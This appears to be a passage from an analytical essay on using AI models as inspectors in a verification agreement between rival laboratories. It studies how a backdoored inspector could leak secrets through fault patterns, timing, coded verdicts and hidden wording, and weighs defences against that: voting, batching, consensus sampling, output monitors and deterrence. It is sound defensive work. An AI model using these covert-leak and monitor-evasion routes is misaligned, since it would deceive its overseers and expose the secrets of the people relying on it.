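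These tests measured unintentional mistakes, and two models that misread the same legal question do not necessarily share a backdoor. The models' origins matter more than their scores for preventing a leak. The parties would need to check that the five models have different base models, different sources of fine-tuning data and, as far as anyone can tell, different owners.

### A disagreement is also a signal

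A backdoored model may be able to block a true verdict even if it cannot force a false one. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, describe a similar problem with devices such as smart cards. Some researchers had advised that cards check their results before releasing them, so that an attacker who disturbed the calculation would never see a wrong answer. Yen and Joye showed that the attacker could still learn bits of the secret key from whether the card gave a correct answer after the disturbance.

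Cankaya applies this to inspections, where the rival's system deliberately produces a wrong result, the comparison fails, and the rival learns one bit from the missing verdict. If all three models must give the same answer, one backdoored model can leak that bit alone by giving a different answer whenever it finds technique X. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate before anyone becomes suspicious.

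The position of a fault can carry much more than one bit. Suppose the parties tolerate up to three faults in 500 inspections, and the rival sees which inspections failed. The number of possible patterns is

1 + 500 + 124,750 + 20,708,500 = 20,833,751,

for zero, one, two and three faults. The base-2 logarithm of that total is about 24.3, so the faults can carry about 24 bits, or eight per fault. If the rival learns only the total, there are four possibilities and the faults can carry 2 bits.

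A supplier willing to face an investigation can exceed the limit of three faults by using a fourth, which raises the maximum leak to 31 bits. Even if no faults were tolerated, a model could still stop the inspections once, and the timing could carry nine bits.

The limit on faults may also need to be higher to allow for disagreements between honest models. If each of three independent models raises false alarms on 1% of compliant records, they will disagree on about 15 of every 500 such records. A pattern of up to 15 faults can carry 94 bits, more than twice the 40 bits available to a single inspector with the same false-alarm rate. This is an upper bound, because honest disagreements would garble some of the message. But requiring imperfect models to agree could increase the leak unless the parties also hide which inspections produced disagreements.

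A majority vote avoids this problem if the gate releases only the result, not the vote count, because the rival can't see that one model dissented. With five models, three would have to collude to force a false verdict, the same number as when three models must all agree. The five-model vote therefore protects better, provided the parties can find five separate suppliers.

The parties could also remove a model that dissents too often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a similar method for groups of models that write text. The method records failures as they happen, identifies models that seem unsafe and excludes them from the group's decisions. In an inspection, the date of an exclusion would itself be a signal, so the parties should announce exclusions only at fixed times.

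### How to spend a leakage budget

A leakage budget is the most information, in bits, that the laboratory is willing to let escape over a set period. To check a plan against it, the laboratory counts the different sequences of events the rival could observe in that period, including verdicts, faults and retries, and takes the base-2 logarithm of that count. Rowstron's limit of 80 bits applies to one session, so a year of sessions needs a separate limit.

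The simplest way to leak fewer bits is to report results in batches. The table assumes 500 inspections over a year, with at most three faults, and a rival that learns only how many faults occurred in each batch.

| When the rival receives the total | Most the faults can carry | Longest wait to learn of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| After every inspection | 24.3 bits | None |
| Weekly | 14.7 bits | One week |
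| Monthly | 8.8 bits | One month |
| Quarterly | 5.1 bits | Three months |
| Yearly | 2 bits | One year |

If a laboratory allowed ten bits a year for faults, it could accept monthly reports but not weekly ones. Longer waits are riskier for the rival, because a laboratory could finish training a forbidden model and put it to use before a yearly report arrived.

One compromise is to report a violation immediately if all three models find it, since no single supplier can fake that result, and to batch only the disagreements. But a cheating laboratory could use its own model to turn a clear violation into a disagreement and delay the report by up to one reporting period. A third party could investigate disagreements on site immediately and alert the rival only after confirming a violation. The rival would lose little time, but the laboratory would have to trust the third party's investigators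 with its secrets.

Batching also hides how long each verdict took. When a result has to go out individually, Cankaya suggests passing it through equipment that the laboratory controls, which can resend it after a random delay. The rival's equipment receives a copy of what goes out, so it can check that the laboratory has not changed it. Random delays blur a timing signal but don't remove it, because if the model always takes longer when it finds technique X, the average over many verdicts will still be longer. A fixed release time, such as noon the next day, removes the signal as long as the model always finishes before then. A day's delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts months, but it could matter if a laboratory is about to release a model.

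Duddu and He remove one source of timing differences inside the machine. Their model always generates a fixed number of word fragments and pads short answers to that length, so the writing time does not depend on the answer.

Follow-up questions can let a rival that planted a backdoor steer the leak. In Rowstron's system, the questioner chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, which helps an honest questioner pursue a suspicion. But a rival can first learn that the laboratory uses X, then choose a question whose wording makes the model look for details. The parties could prevent this by fixing all the questions before the first answer, though the answers could still carry just as many bits.

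The drawback is that an honest questioner who gets a suspicious answer must wait until the next session to pursue it. The laboratory could not rewrite the old files in the meantime if it had already committed to their hashes, but it could continue the forbidden work. Retries also need a limit, because the model could leak more information through each one. The parties could allow one automatic retry and count its possible outcomes against the budget.

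### Screening written reasons

If the rival insists on written reasons, voting becomes harder because two honest models almost never write the same paragraph. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a way to compare them without requiring identical text:

1. Pick one of k models at random and have it write a candidate answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to write exactly that text.
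3. Release the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all k. Here s is the number of models that the parties assume are safe.
4. If the text fails, start again. After R failures, release nothing.

A backdoored model that hides a message in its wording will often choose text that the other models would be very unlikely to write, which the procedure will usually reject. Kalai and colleagues prove that the unsafe models can influence each answer by at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 4, that is 2.3 bits, while a 100-fragment explanation from a single backdoored model could carry 100 bits.

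Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. The method never released a picture with a hidden number. It released nothing for 37% of the prompts when R was 1, but always released a picture when R was 4. However, the two honest sources were the same image model, so they gave every picture the same likelihood. Kalai and colleagues warn that different language models may have very little overlap, in which case the method would usually release nothing.

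The method is also weakest against the shortest secrets. An honest model's text will match a one-bit message half the time by chance, so the procedure has little to reject. The 2.3-bit limit applies to each answer, so the leak adds up over repeated inspections. A short list of agreed reasons would be more practical, because honest models would often choose the same one. A list of 16 can carry at most four bits per verdict, even without consensus sampling.

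Duddu and He instead screen the output for secrets. The data owner decides which items are sensitive, and a second model, the monitor, checks each answer for them, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions. If the monitor finds one, another step rewrites the answer to leave it out. In tests with hostile questions, unprotected models repeated sensitive items word for word in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and task. With the monitor and the training against repeating private text, the average was at most 4%.

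This would protect a laboratory from a careless inspector or a questioner who tricks the model into quoting a file. It would not stop a coded verdict, because the monitor would find no secret in the words "not compliant". A keyed message hidden in the wording of an explanation would probably pass too. Rewriting every explanation, not just those the monitor flags, might scramble such a message, but Kalai and colleagues cite hidden messages that survive paraphrasing.

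The test results also depend on what counted as sensitive. Duddu and He used a tool that finds names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If the tool missed something, the monitor did not screen for it and the tests did not count it as a leak, so Duddu and He describe their leakage figures as a lower bound. A list of sensitive items made this way would not include a training technique unless the laboratory added it. The laboratory should then give the list only to the monitor, because a backdoored inspector could use it to choose what to steal.

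The same type of model, Qwen3-8B, served as the monitor and also judged whether the released answers still revealed secrets indirectly. The judge could therefore easily miss the same disguised secrets that the monitor missed. The results for word-for-word leaks do not have this problem because they came from a simple text comparison.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some of the cryptographers who proved that backdoors can be undetectable have also shown how to remove certain backdoors without detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

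The approach builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u's cancel, so the answer is still x + y, but the program never received x and y together. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This corrects for a mistake the program would make on x + y itself, without the user having to find that mistake.

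Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a number from many variables by a nearly linear rule. To get a clean prediction for a chosen input, they pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, get the model's predictions for those two, and extend the line to the chosen input. They repeat this several times and take the median. An attacker who has corrupted the prediction at the chosen input gains nothing, because the method never queries the model there. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, but small errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

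Similar results hold when the correct answers are close to a polynomial or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few yes/no inputs. The proofs also require the inputs to follow a suitable known distribution, such as a uniform one. The results hold however malicious the supplier makes the model, provided it is accurate on average, which the user can test.

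An inspector does not meet these conditions. Nobody knows how to combine verdicts on random sets of files into the correct verdict on a particular laboratory's files. The parties could have a model reduce the logs to ten yes/no facts and then apply a shallow decision tree to them, but engineers could write that tree as ordinary code. The backdoor would be in the model that extracts the facts, where the method does not apply.

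A looser version of the idea is to rename variables, shuffle files and reword comments at random, then take the most common verdict across the altered copies. This might break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase or order. But Goldwasser and colleagues explain that testing small variations of one input does not protect against a malicious supplier, who can corrupt the answers to all the variations. If the trigger is the use of technique X, renaming variables does not remove it.

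### Whether a supplier would fear exposure

Since some leakage will always be possible, the parties might try to make suppliers afraid to use it. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a party is deterred if

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > expected gain.

This favours the defender when any slip exposes the cheat. But the cheat can pass off a backdoored inspector's false alarm as an error, because honest models raise false alarms too. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A technical fault does not show whether the cause was malice, a software error or a cosmic ray. If the parties excuse every fault, they deter nobody, but if they treat every fault as an attack, the agreement will soon collapse.

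Suppose the laboratory can trace 2% of deliberate false alarms to a backdoor. To deter the supplier, its loss from exposure would then have to be more than 50 times its gain from each alarm. A supplier that used three false alarms a year would have about a 6% chance of exposure each year, and its cumulative chance would take more than 11 years to reach 50%.

The laboratory can improve its odds by investigating every false alarm to see which files set off the model. If it has a copy of the model, it can then run paired tests on those files to find the secret responsible. Rowstron's design would also give the laboratory an encrypted log, which only it can open, of what the auditor read and how it reasoned. However, a backdoored model's log may not give the real reason for the alarm.

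Finding the cause lets the laboratory reject the model. To punish the supplier, the laboratory would need proof. As in an audit, showing that proof would reveal technique X, and what the laboratory found might still look like an accident of training. The laboratory could show the proof only to a third party that both sides trust.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal. The parties would also agree on steps for investigating the rest, disclosing more at each step until they can tell whether error or malice caused the fault. The working paper does not define these steps. Cankaya also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether a chance of detection could deter backdoors while methods for verifying training are still immature.

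The parties could avoid having to determine intent by penalising every false alarm, for example by having the supplier pay a fee or give up a later inspection. A supplier would then benefit from a deliberate false alarm only if the gain outweighed the penalty. But honest suppliers would respond by making their models less sensitive, and those models would miss more violations.

A company that sells inspectors may be easier to deter than a government, because exposure could destroy its business. The CIA kept Crypto AG's machines rigged for decades, partly because customers accepted innocent explanations for the flaws. A government could also leave a backdoor unused for years, so that investigators would have no false alarms to trace. It could then use the backdoor once in a crisis, when a single answer might be worth more to it than the agreement.
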